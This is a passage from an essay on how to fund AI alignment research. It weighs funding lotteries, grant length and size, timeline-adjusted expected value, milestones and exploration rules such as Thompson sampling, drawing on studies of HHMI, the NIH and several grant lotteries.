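A funder without such a model can't calculate those expected values. It may know that W, X and Y are all plausible, but not how plausible each one is. If it chooses W, it may be wrong every time. If it draws among the three, it has a one in three chance of being right whichever is best, which is the source of MERIT's advantage in the table.

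That advantage exists only before the draw. If chance picks W, the funder ends up with V and W, just as it would have by following the averages, and it could still be wrong about W. The advantage therefore offers little reassurance for a single large grant. But across forty similar decisions with separate draws, the funder could expect to choose correctly in about thirteen, however misleading the scores were.

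An alignment funder may not be in this position. If it has just divided its budget using credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it can hardly claim to have no probabilities. But it might have a credence in each agenda and still have no idea how much better a proposal scored 7 is than one scored 6 when the scores come from three overworked reviewers. It could then have probabilities for dividing the budget among agendas but only ranges for choosing between proposals.

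The proof also covers only picking the best proposals from existing scores. It leaves out how a lottery might affect applicants' effort, who applies, how long reviewers argue over near ties, and what the funder can learn later by comparing winners with losers. A funder that is confident in its probabilities could still hold a draw for those reasons.

### What happened when funders tried it

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for its Explorer Grants in 2013. Reviewers shortlisted applicants and the council picked the winners from the shortlist by lot, so winners and losers should have differed only by chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used the lottery to measure what the grants achieved, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with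 a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. For citations the ratio was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43).

These figures are compatible with winners publishing anywhere from a third less than losers to almost two fifths more. The council would need about four times as many researchers to halve the width of the intervals. Some of the losers may also have found money elsewhere, and bold ideas can take longer than four years to produce results. The comparison can't show whether the lottery chose better or worse projects than a panel would have, since everyone in it went through the same lottery. But it shows that a lottery can give a funder a fair comparison group at almost no extra cost, which no ordinary competition does.

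The British Academy has run a larger trial with its Small Research Grants in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, its fellows have checked whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw has decided among the roughly 60% that do. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reported that the number of applicants had risen by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards.

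Most of that change came from who applied. The group's share of awards was 0.85 times its share of applications before the trial and 0.89 times afterwards. Those ratios come from rounded percentages, so the small improvement may not be real. A before-and-after comparison could also reflect changes unrelated to the lottery. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) addressed this by using two of the academy's fellowship schemes that had no lottery as a comparison. They still found about 500 extra applicants a year and a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

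Attracting more applicants helps a funder that wants to reach unfamiliar people, but it works against the aim of saving time. With 70% more applications, each one would have to take 41% less effort to keep the total the same. The academy hasn't said whether the effort per application fell that much. It also doesn't yet know how the research turned out, because grants last up to two years. It has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

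A few smaller experiments show how people react to funding lotteries. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) studied an internal fund at the University of Leeds with 26 eligible applications. The six ranked in the upper middle entered a draw for one grant. Participants thought the draw made the process modestly more efficient and less biased, but several worried that it was blunt, unfair or a threat to quality. People who have been through a lottery seem more relaxed about it. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, who favoured the lottery by about two to one.

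A German funder drew lots before peer review instead of after it, so that it could decide in advance how many reviews to pay for. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) reports more women and lower estimated costs, although the data are observational. Drawing lots first could appeal to an alignment funder with hundreds of applications and three grantmakers. But if it reads only a quarter of the applications, it will reject about three quarters of the best ones unread.

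Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Adrian Barnett worked on the Australian study, the New Zealand comparison and the British analysis, and he is also an advocate of lotteries. In his 2016 letter *Funding by Lottery*, he supported Fang and Casadevall and blamed the slow spread of lotteries on agency staff and politicians who found them unpalatable. His results don't read like advocacy, since the New Zealand comparison found no clear benefit from winning a grant. Still, trials run by people who expect lotteries to fail would be useful.

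### Rival agendas in one draw

None of these trials involved a choice between research agendas whose supporters doubt each other's work. Suppose 100 alignment proposals pass a quality threshold, 80 of them empirical and 20 foundational, and the funder draws 25 winners. On average, five winners will be foundational, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. In roughly one round in seven, the number will be two or fewer, or eight or more. The split depends only on the mix of qualifying proposals and on chance, not on anyone's view of the two agendas.

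An agenda's share of the pool is a poor guide to how much funding it deserves. That share depends on how many people work on the agenda, how easily they can turn an idea into a proposal, and how well they know the funder. If empirical researchers sent in another 80 eligible proposals next year, the expected number of foundational winners would fall from five to fewer than three, even if theory were just as promising as before. Researchers could also increase their agenda's share deliberately by splitting one project into four proposals.

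Reviewers' bias can also shape the pool. The 80 empirical and 20 foundational applications might be what remained after reviewers passed 80% of 100 empirical applications and 40% of 50 foundational ones. Foundational research would then have fallen from a third of the applications to a fifth of the pool before the draw, and a fair draw would preserve that bias in the grants.

A lottery that gives every proposal equal odds also tends to give agendas with more expensive projects a larger share of the money than of the grants. If a foundational project costs $200,000 and an empirical one $800,000, five foundational winners get $1m and twenty empirical winners get $16m, so foundational research receives a fifth of the grants but 6% of the money.

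Holding a separate draw for each agenda would fix the number of winners from each. For example, the funder could draw 10 winners from the 20 foundational proposals and 15 from the 80 empirical ones. Each foundational proposal would then have a 50% chance of winning, and each empirical one a 19% chance. But the funder would first have to decide how many winners to draw from each group, which requires credences and a view about diminishing returns. Empirical researchers may well call the unequal odds unfair, and the funder can answer them only by defending the split.

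Two projects that are useful only together should share one ticket. If they had separate tickets in the draw of 25 from 100, both would win only about 6% of the time. The funder should also settle any objection that a proposal could cause harm before the draw, because any proposal entered might win.

Established research groups are also poor candidates for a lottery. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* notes that gaps in funding could hurt large groups disproportionately. A laboratory with fifteen staff can't dismiss them after losing one draw and rehire them after winning the next. Lots are better suited to small grants for individuals within one agenda, where there are many similar proposals and unsuccessful applicants can soon reapply.

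That describes rounds like grantmaking.ai's fairly well, at least if the organisers first sort the proposals by agenda. A draw among its 91 endorsed projects would also have allowed a comparison about the size of New Zealand's, between 33 winners and 58 losers. One round would be too small to show whether the grants helped, so the organisers would have to repeat it several times with the same rules and measures of success.

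## Setting the length, size and terms of grants

After a funder chooses grantees, by score or by lottery, it has to set the terms of their grants, which can change the research. A mathematician who has to show progress within six months will probably choose a problem she can advance in that time.

### Patient and impatient funding in medicine

The best-known evidence comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

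HHMI appoints scientists as investigators and lets them choose and change their research. Appointments ran for five years until 2017, when HHMI extended them to seven, according to *Nature*. The first review is lenient. The blog Nintil puts the renewal rate above 80% and the median length of support at 16 years. Investigators who fail a review get two more years of funding to wind down. NIH grants mostly ran for three to five years and paid for a specific plan. In *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH*, Azoulay (2015) describes grant officers combing through annual reports to check that scientists had delivered on their aims. For a scientist without tenure, he writes, open-ended exploration "bordered on career suicide".

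Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. MIT News reported that a 2009 draft also compared them with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects.

HHMI picks unusually good scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. To correct for this, the study estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their publications, NIH funding, career age and similar facts, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI investigators. It then compared changes over time instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If HHMI's scientists went from two top papers a year to four, and the weighted comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect of HHMI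 funding would be one extra paper a year.

By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39% and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators changed topics more, used newer keywords and were cited in a wider range of journals.

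Azoulay and colleagues interpret the rise in both hits and flops as a sign of riskier research. The flops are weaker evidence than they look, because a scientist who wrote 39% more papers of the same kind would produce about 39% more flops. But a 39% increase in papers can't explain a near doubling of the top papers. Some effects on novelty were tiny. Nintil points out that the keywords were newer by about 0.027 years, or ten days.

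### Why tolerating failure can encourage exploration

A theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, predicts this pattern. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) summarises it as a choice between a safe project and a risky one that is less likely to succeed at first. To get researchers to try the risky project, a funder has to tolerate early failure and reward later success.

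Suppose a researcher has two periods of work. A familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds; otherwise it never does. If she uses the familiar method twice, she can expect one success. If she tries the new method first and returns to the familiar one if it fails, she can expect 0.4 successes in the first period and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in all, so the funder would like her to start with the new method.

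If the funder reviews her after the first period and renews only successful grants, she has a 50% chance of renewal with the familiar method and 40% with the new one, so she chooses the familiar method. If the funder ignores the first period and judges her on the second, her chance is 50% if she stays with the familiar method and 70% if she tries the new one first, so she tries the new one, as the funder wants.

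The example works only if she learns from the first attempt. If she couldn't tell whether the new method was sound, she would do best to return to the familiar one, and her expected total would fall to 0.9. Patient funding is therefore most valuable where researchers can discover their own mistakes, which can be difficult in foundational research. A failed proof can show within months that an approach doesn't work, but a new definition of agency might look promising for years without anyone knowing whether it is right.

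Other models address the risk that a researcher will take the money and do something else. Carnehl and colleagues describe one by Green and Taylor, in which the best grant has a fixed deadline and pays more for finishing early. If the project has an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, the best grant has a soft deadline for that step and a hard one for the whole project. Paying for early results is the opposite of what Manso recommends, so a funder has to decide whether idleness or caution worries it more. Many alignment researchers could earn more at an AI company, which suggests that caution is the bigger problem.

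### How far to trust the comparison

The main objection to the HHMI study is that HHMI may have chosen scientists who would have done better anyway. Before their appointments, HHMI's investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. The model used for weighting explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and HHMI's committee had information that wasn't in the model, partly because it interviewed candidates. Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers by past returns. Skilled and lucky managers look alike when they are picked, but the lucky ones do worse afterwards. The comparison group's output of top papers did decline, and the study doesn't explain why.

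Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups' work had been equally novel beforehand, that similar people sat on both selection panels, and that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't put themselves forward. Nintil answers that universities knew what HHMI liked. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method. Difference-in-differences without the weighting gives 43% more top papers instead of 96%, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that their larger estimate is more exposed to trends that began before the appointment.

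Prestige might also have earned the investigators extra citations. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this with papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them, since the money couldn't have improved those. They found a small, short-lived boost, which the journalist Bob Grant reported as 12% for papers published just before the appointment, based on more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators.

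A small boost in citations can produce a larger increase in the number of highly cited papers. Suppose that doubling a citation threshold cuts the number of papers that reach it to a quarter. Giving every paper 12% more citations would then increase the number that reach a given threshold by about 25%. If the boost also applied to later papers, which the test didn't cover, prestige could account for a quarter of the 96% estimate and more than half of the 43% estimate.

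Nobody has separated the effect of freedom from the effect of extra money, either. HHMI support is worth about $1m a year, although some of it replaced other funding. The investigators' NIH funding went from 1.35 times the comparison group's before appointment to 0.82 times by the end of their careers. The terms have also become more similar since the study. It described a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but Nintil found that fewer than one in ten of the NIH's standard grants are now that short.

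Nintil found more than 400 citations of the study but no serious attempt to challenge it, which is odd for such a large claimed effect. The closest thing to a second test is an evaluation of the NIH's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for up to five years based on a CV and a broad outline. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers by 35 Pioneers and several comparison groups. The Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators, and better than both the award's finalists and matched holders of ordinary grants. But the finalists were slightly weaker to begin with, so selection could explain this result too. The Pioneers matched HHMI investigators with shorter, smaller awards, which also suggests that much of the extra money and time HHMI gives may be unnecessary.

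Patient funding of proven scientists therefore probably helps, but a funder shouldn't expect it to double their best work. Azoulay doubts that the model can expand far beyond a small elite, and HHMI has only about 250 investigators.

### Length, money and job security

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 American professors about hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They randomly varied the size from $100,000 to $2m and the length from two to ten years, and asked each professor to pick the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

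Myers and Tham asked professors about hypothetical grants, and only 3% responded. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects. Smaller grants seemed to favour new directions, but that result was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of effects tested. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% altered the choice of strategy by one or two percentage points.

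An untenured professor still has to satisfy a tenure committee, which may be why a longer grant doesn't make her bolder. An independent alignment researcher has no such committee, and if the grant pays her salary, her job security depends on it. Grant length might therefore matter more to her than to the professors in the survey.

Myers and Tham also found that the average professor would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of a typical grant in the experiment, for an extra year to spend it. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges, one NIH institute offers more stable grants in exchange for an average cut of 12%, and uses the savings to support more scientists. By Myers and Tham's estimate, a typical professor would want roughly two more years in return for that cut.

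Researchers whose work needs little equipment cared more about time. An alignment funder could therefore offer every winner a choice between $600,000 over three years and $500,000 over five. Theorists would probably choose the longer grant more often than experimenters, and the funder wouldn't have to guess who needed it.

### A few large grants or many small ones

Studies of grant size mostly favour small grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that the impact of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines rose only weakly with funding, so holders of large grants achieved less per dollar. This held for the number of papers, total citations, the most-cited paper and the number of highly cited papers. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) reports that average citations quickly plateau as funding rises. In *The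 effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine*, the grants that produced the most emerging topics per yen were worth less than 5 million yen (very roughly $40,000) over three years. *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grants* (2022) finds that institutions with about 100 or more awards also tend to be less productive per dollar.

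None of these funders assigned grant sizes at random. Large grants may go to people whose work is expensive, and the recipients' laboratories may train researchers who later publish elsewhere. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives several arguments for concentrating funding, including that talent is very unevenly distributed, that some groups need a critical mass, and that some shared facilities are too expensive for any small grant.

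In the Pioneer evaluation, whether Pioneer grants outperformed ordinary NIH grants depends on the measure. The same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations, but the Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those from the random grants. The evaluation didn't adjust that advantage for cost, and a funder betting on rare successes would need the adjusted figure.

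In alignment, small grants can outnumber the people qualified to use them. Resolution's $108m base grant would pay for 5,400 grants of $20,000, but there aren't 5,400 people ready to work on alignment theory. Spreading the money across small grants is realistic for interpretability and red-teaming, which many more researchers could take up.

### Funding people or projects

Funders often cite the HHMI results as a reason to "fund people, not projects". Nintil argues that most programmes mix the two. An applicant's reputation influences NIH panels, and HHMI considers what a scientist intends to study. Possible arrangements range from paying for a defined piece of work, and stopping if it misses its milestones, to funding a scientist for life with no accountability.

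Funding people is useful when researchers learn things that should change their plans. Seven of the 21 Pioneers interviewed had changed their research from what they had proposed. But the funder has to know whom to trust, which takes time and favours insiders. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation told his staff to visit scientists at home, build up confidential files on them over many years, and fund only those about whom they felt no hesitation.

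Early luck can also lead to more funding later. In The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, Thijs Bol and colleagues compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just below it won half as much grant money as those just above, partly because they applied less often. A funder that relies on track records would mistake some of that gap for a difference in talent.

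Canada once spent about C$100m a year, roughly a sixth of its health research budget, on seven-year grants of this type. It later ended them over inequalities in who received them. Nintil found no analysis of whether they improved the science.

In alignment, the GTR AI Safety Fund says it funds people instead of set projects. The German investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with €50m to spend over three to seven years. Manifund reports that applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and that the fund aims to respond within 21 days. Funding people suits foundational research whose direction is hard to predict, but very few people in the field have the kind of track record HHMI relies on. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer that could help, in which the funder supports every first-time applicant and then renews funding only for those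 who delivered. An alignment funder with a limited budget could start with small project grants and offer freedom to those who use them well.

### When there may not be time

HHMI can wait 16 years for a scientist's best work, but an alignment funder may not have that long. Suppose a fast programme is sure to produce results before transformative AI arrives, and a slow one has probability p of doing so. Suppose the slow programme's results would be worth r times as much as the fast one's if they arrived in time, and nothing if they came later. The slow programme's expected value is then p × r, compared with 1 for the fast one, so the funder should prefer the slow programme only if p is greater than 1/r.

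The two invented evaluators who disagreed about carry-over gave a 60% and a 40% chance that transformative AI would arrive within three years. If the risk is the same every year, those credences imply the following:

| Years until results | A's chance that they arrive in time | Minimum r for A | B's chance that they arrive in time | Minimum r for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 1.4 | 84% | 1.2 |
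| 3 | 40% | 2.5 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 22% | 4.6 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 7 | 12% | 8.5 | 30% | 3.3 |

To satisfy A, a three-year theory project has to be worth two and a half times as much as quick empirical work. That is plausible for a theorem that might apply to much stronger systems. A seven-year project has to be worth eight or nine times as much, which is harder to believe. Each project's length should include the time developers need to put the result into use.

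A slow programme is much easier to justify if it produces useful partial results early. If it is worth five times as much as the fast one but all of that value comes at the end, it needs a 20% chance of finishing in time to match the fast one. If a tenth of its value came early, as useful lemmas or warnings about failed approaches, it would need only about an 11% chance, since 0.5 + 4.5p is greater than 1 when p, the chance of finishing in time, is above 0.11. A funder could reasonably ask researchers proposing a long theoretical project which of its intermediate results would be useful on their own.

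Short timelines are a reason to avoid research that produces results late, but a much weaker reason to avoid long commitments. A funder can guarantee a researcher's salary for five years and still hope for results in one. If transformative AI arrives in the second year, the promise will have cost little, and it may have persuaded her to leave a permanent job. A funder could also provide security cheaply by copying HHMI's wind-down money. Suppose a team has $3m for three years and a 20% chance of losing its renewal. Promising six months of further support if that happens would cost the funder $500,000 one time in five, or $100,000 on average, which is about 3% of the grant. The team could then attempt something risky without having to look for new jobs in its final year.

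### Terms on offer in 2026

Alignment funders now offer very different terms, from a few days' wait for a small grant to nine-figure commitments:

| Funding | Amount | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108m, plus $52m on conditions | Six weeks from first conversation |
| Coefficient Giving's grant for Tsimerman's institute | $10m | 12 days from first conversation |
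| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months | About four weeks |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Five days on average |
| Corrigibility Research Fund prizes | $75,000 so far | Paid for finished work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund inspection prize | $5m to $20m | Paid for inspections that take place |

The extra $52m for Resolution, about a third of the total, depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This handles uncertainty about growth well, because Coefficient can see how many good theorists join, and how much of their work AI systems take over, before committing all the money. But a team that can get more money by hiring has a reason to lower its standards. Neither condition depends on a research result. Manso would approve of that, but it leaves Coefficient without an automatic way to cut spending if the theory goes badly.

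Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution could close if Coefficient changed its mind. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside research and shared infrastructure. This uses Resolution's expertise, but it also has Resolution judging work that may compete with its own.

Coefficient Giving has cut delays especially for grants clearly above its bar. On A's timelines, if a project's results come a fixed time after it starts, a five-month wait lowers the chance that they arrive in time by about 12%, compared with 1% for a 12-day wait. To justify taking five months, a review would have to raise the average value of the grants by about 14% on A's timelines, or about 7% on B's. A longer review could easily do that for an unfamiliar theory, but would be less likely to for a team the grantmaker has known for years. Fast approval is therefore a good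 response to uncertainty about timelines, but it fails when a grantmaker mistakes familiarity for quality.

Coefficient also offers money in stages through Project Tailwind, its programme for people founding AI safety organisations. The first tier is $200,000 to $2m, the second is up to $20m and the third can exceed $200m. Staging limits the loss if a founder turns out to be unsuitable. Vilkkumaa and colleagues go further, using a model that Nintil discusses to recommend starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that researchers decide what to propose partly by how long they expect to have, so if they know a funder stops projects early, they won't propose slow ones.

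BlueDot's small grants are a cheap way to find out what unknown people can do. By 1 November, Manifund counted 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, or about $7,200 each, not including Seed Grants. If most of them achieve nothing, BlueDot has lost little and may have discovered a few excellent researchers. But the grants are poorly suited to slow theoretical work. Someone trying to define agency could spend six months of funding and have to reapply before knowing whether the idea was any good, like the researcher in Manso's model who is reviewed after the first period. BlueDot partly addresses this by introducing Seed Grant holders to larger funders.

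Prizes for finished work remove the need to predict who will succeed. Carnehl and colleagues think prizes work best when the funder can define success exactly, and cite the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1908 and awarded in 1997. A precise conjecture about debate would suit a prize well now that anyone with access to a strong AI model can attempt a proof. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize also has a fairly definite target. It will reward whoever initiates independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies to look for security risks before the companies release their models. People can ask the fund in advance whether their plan would qualify.

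A prize for "the right definition of agency" would leave the judges to decide which definition is right. The Corrigibility Research Fund chooses among existing work, so it doesn't have to specify the answer in advance. But a prize for finished work encourages new research only if people expect more prizes.

Prizes also leave researchers to pay their own costs. Someone who needs $50,000 to live on while working, and has a 10% chance of winning, would need a $500,000 prize to break even on average. For the same money, a funder could give ten such people $50,000 each in advance. The prize would mainly attract people with savings or a salary from elsewhere. The Corrigibility Research Fund has reduced this problem by offering $132,000 in grants for new work alongside its $75,000 in prizes.

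## Checking results and moving money between agendas

The decisive test of an alignment agenda may come too late for a funder to move money in response. The funder therefore has to rely on earlier, weaker evidence, and should decide beforehand how much weight to give it.

### Agreeing on a milestone in advance

Suppose the funder in the $100m example still gives agenda B a credence of 0.30. Before making any grants, it asks a supporter and a critic of B to agree on a milestone and a date. For debate, the milestone could be training an estimator that meets the theorem's conditions on a small model. For agent foundations, it could be a definition of agency that gives the right answer on cases the critic listed beforehand.

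The supporter and critic also have to agree on how likely the researchers are to meet the milestone if B is sound, and how likely if it isn't. If they agree on 0.6 and 0.2, the overall chance of success is 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the researchers succeed, the funder's credence in B rises from 0.30 to 0.18/0.32, or 0.56. If they fail, it falls to 0.12/0.68, or 0.18.

With logarithmic returns, B's budget would go from $30m to $56m after a success or $18m after a failure. With square-root returns, it would go from $20m to $69m or $6m. Few research teams can more than triple in size in a year, so the funder would have to make such changes in steps. The funder doesn't have to tie anyone's salary to the milestone, and doing so would undo the benefit of tolerating early failure.

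A milestone that both sides expect the researchers to meet doesn't help the funder judge whether B is sound. If the chance of success is 0.95 whether or not B is sound, the funder's credence after a success is still 0.30. Many ordinary grant milestones, such as hiring two researchers or holding a workshop, have this problem, and proving a theorem may be starting to have it too. If AI raises the chance of a proof to 0.9 for a sound agenda and 0.7 for an unsound one, a success raises the credence only to 0.36.

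A funder can compare draft milestones with a formula that *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses to score forecasting questions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. A milestone's value is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result is known. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, entropy falls from 0.88 to an average of 0.77, a gain of 0.11. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the gain is about 0.005, a twentieth as much.

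People who agree on a milestone may still disagree after seeing the result. Suppose a supporter starts with a credence of 0.70 that an agenda is sound and a critic starts with 0.10. Both accept that the chance of success is 0.6 if the agenda is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. A success raises their credences to 0.88 and 0.25, slightly further apart than before. The critic would need three independent successes to reach 0.75. Agreeing on how the budget will change is therefore more useful than agreeing on what to believe.

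Actual disputes may be even harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

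The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. A funder may therefore need supporters to choose one milestone and critics to choose another. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, which is another reason to collect evaluators' credences, as well as their scores, before any discussion.

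Good milestones take work to write. For the *Conditional trees* project, researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. The questions due to be answered in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. AI models may soon help write milestones. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to name events that would shift the odds on 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far prices moved when the events were settled. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. But scores rose closely with general ability, and companies have released much stronger models since.

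### What a trial grant is worth

A funder that always backs the agenda that looks best may never discover that another is better. Statisticians call this strategy exploitation, because it relies on what is already known. The alternative is exploration, which means spending some money on other agendas to learn about them.

Suppose a funder has made enough grants to agenda A to be sure that 40% of them produce a useful result. Grants to agenda B produce an equally useful result 60% of the time if B is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the funder thinks B has a 30% chance of being sound, B's expected rate is 32%, so a funder that considers only the next grant will always choose A.

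A trial grant to B produces 0.08 fewer useful results on average than a grant to A. If it succeeds, the credence rises to 0.56 and B's expected rate to 42.5%, which is 2.5 points better than A's. This happens 32% of the time, so the trial adds 0.32 × 0.025 = 0.008 to the expected value of each later grant of the same size. The trial makes up for its initial loss only if at least ten later grants depend on the result, so a $500,000 trial is worthwhile if it will guide more than $5m of later spending. The threshold is somewhat lower if the funder can keep learning and switch back to A. A funder that expects transformative AI to arrive before it can spend that $5m should explore less.

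The funder can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop testing B. After a failed trial, its credence in B is 0.18, and it should prefer B to A only if that credence rises above 0.50. That would take two successes in a row, which has about a 10% chance. If each trial takes a year and the funder thinks it has only one year left, it should stop now, because one more trial could not change what it funds.

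### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a rule for exploring, with medical trials in mind. Before each grant, the funder draws a possible success rate for each agenda at random, according to its credences, and funds the agenda with the highest rate. The rate drawn for A is always 40%. The rate drawn for B is 60% with probability 0.30 and 20% otherwise, so B gets the next grant 30% of the time. After each result from B, the funder updates its credence and repeats the process.

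| Results from B so far | Chance that B gets the next grant |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One success | 56% |
| Two successes | 79% |
| One failure | 18% |
| Two failures | 10% |
| Three failures | 5% |

B's chance never falls to zero, so a run of bad luck can't rule it out permanently. A funder that makes only a few large grants could use these percentages to divide its budget instead of leaving each grant to chance. But the rule doesn't account for how much time is left, so it keeps exploring even when there will be no later grants to benefit.

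A bigger problem for alignment is that the rule favours agendas with quick results. Suppose B is a theory agenda that needs four years to produce a result, while A reports every year. If the funder counts each year without a result as a failure, B's chance of the next grant falls to 18%, then 10%, then 5%, just before its first result is due. Yet the funder has learned almost nothing about whether the theory is sound. If a sound theory had a 10% chance of an early result and an unsound one a 5% chance, a year without one should lower its credence in B only from 0.30 to 0.29.

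The funder should therefore update its view of an agenda only when a milestone comes due. It can also ask researchers on slow agendas for partial results that would distinguish a sound approach from an unsound one, such as a proof that a proposed definition has no obvious counterexamples of a certain type. If supporters can't name any such result within the time available, that is a good reason for a small budget but not evidence that the theory is wrong.

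### Which agendas each measure favours

These calculations need some way to recognise a useful result, and every available measure suits some kinds of work better than others.

| Measure | Work it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Agendas with many researchers | Measures attention within a field |
| Adoption by AI companies | Tools and methods for current models | Misses work meant for later systems |
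| Later funding from others | Organisations that can grow | Repeats other funders' opinions |
| Scored forecasts | Projects with definite, dated outcomes | Forecasters may choose easy questions |
| Expert re-rating | Agendas close to the experts' own | May repeat the original disagreement |
| Replication | Experiments with a clear procedure | A result can be repeatable but irrelevant |

Adoption is probably the best evidence that somebody outside the field finds the work useful. In 2023 Manifund's grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which went on to build interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Resolution concedes that theory hasn't influenced companies' training so far. That could mean that theory is useless or that it isn't finished, so adoption can't settle the dispute between the two kinds of agenda. Companies may also adopt a method because it makes their products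 more capable.

Replication works well for a monitoring experiment because a second team can run it on another model. For a proof, Lean can do much of the checking. Definitions are harder to check, but a funder could pay a second group to apply a new definition of agency to a problem its inventors hadn't considered and see whether the definition is useful there.

### Asking experts to look again

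In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to assess MIRI's research agenda on agent foundations. MIRI chose five of its recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed most of them. A staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a scenario that now looks much more likely than it did then.

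Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5m a year for two years it had considered. It said that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research. This gave the grant a rough stopping rule, but Open Philanthropy didn't specify what evidence would be enough to renew it.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to understand the work. If so, bad reviews were almost equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's credence. A good review would be much more informative. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of being impressed if the progress is real and a 2% chance otherwise. A credence of 0.30 that the progress is real would then fall only to 0.28 after a bad review but rise to 0.68 after a good one.

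In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75m over three years, although it was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions. By then it was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

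One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder has consulted many people. With the same probabilities, one good review out of ten would raise the credence from 0.30 to about 0.50, if the reviewers judged independently. A funder should decide in advance how many experts to ask and count all their answers. Otherwise, supporters or critics of an agenda can keep asking experts until one agrees with them.

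### What funders found when they looked back

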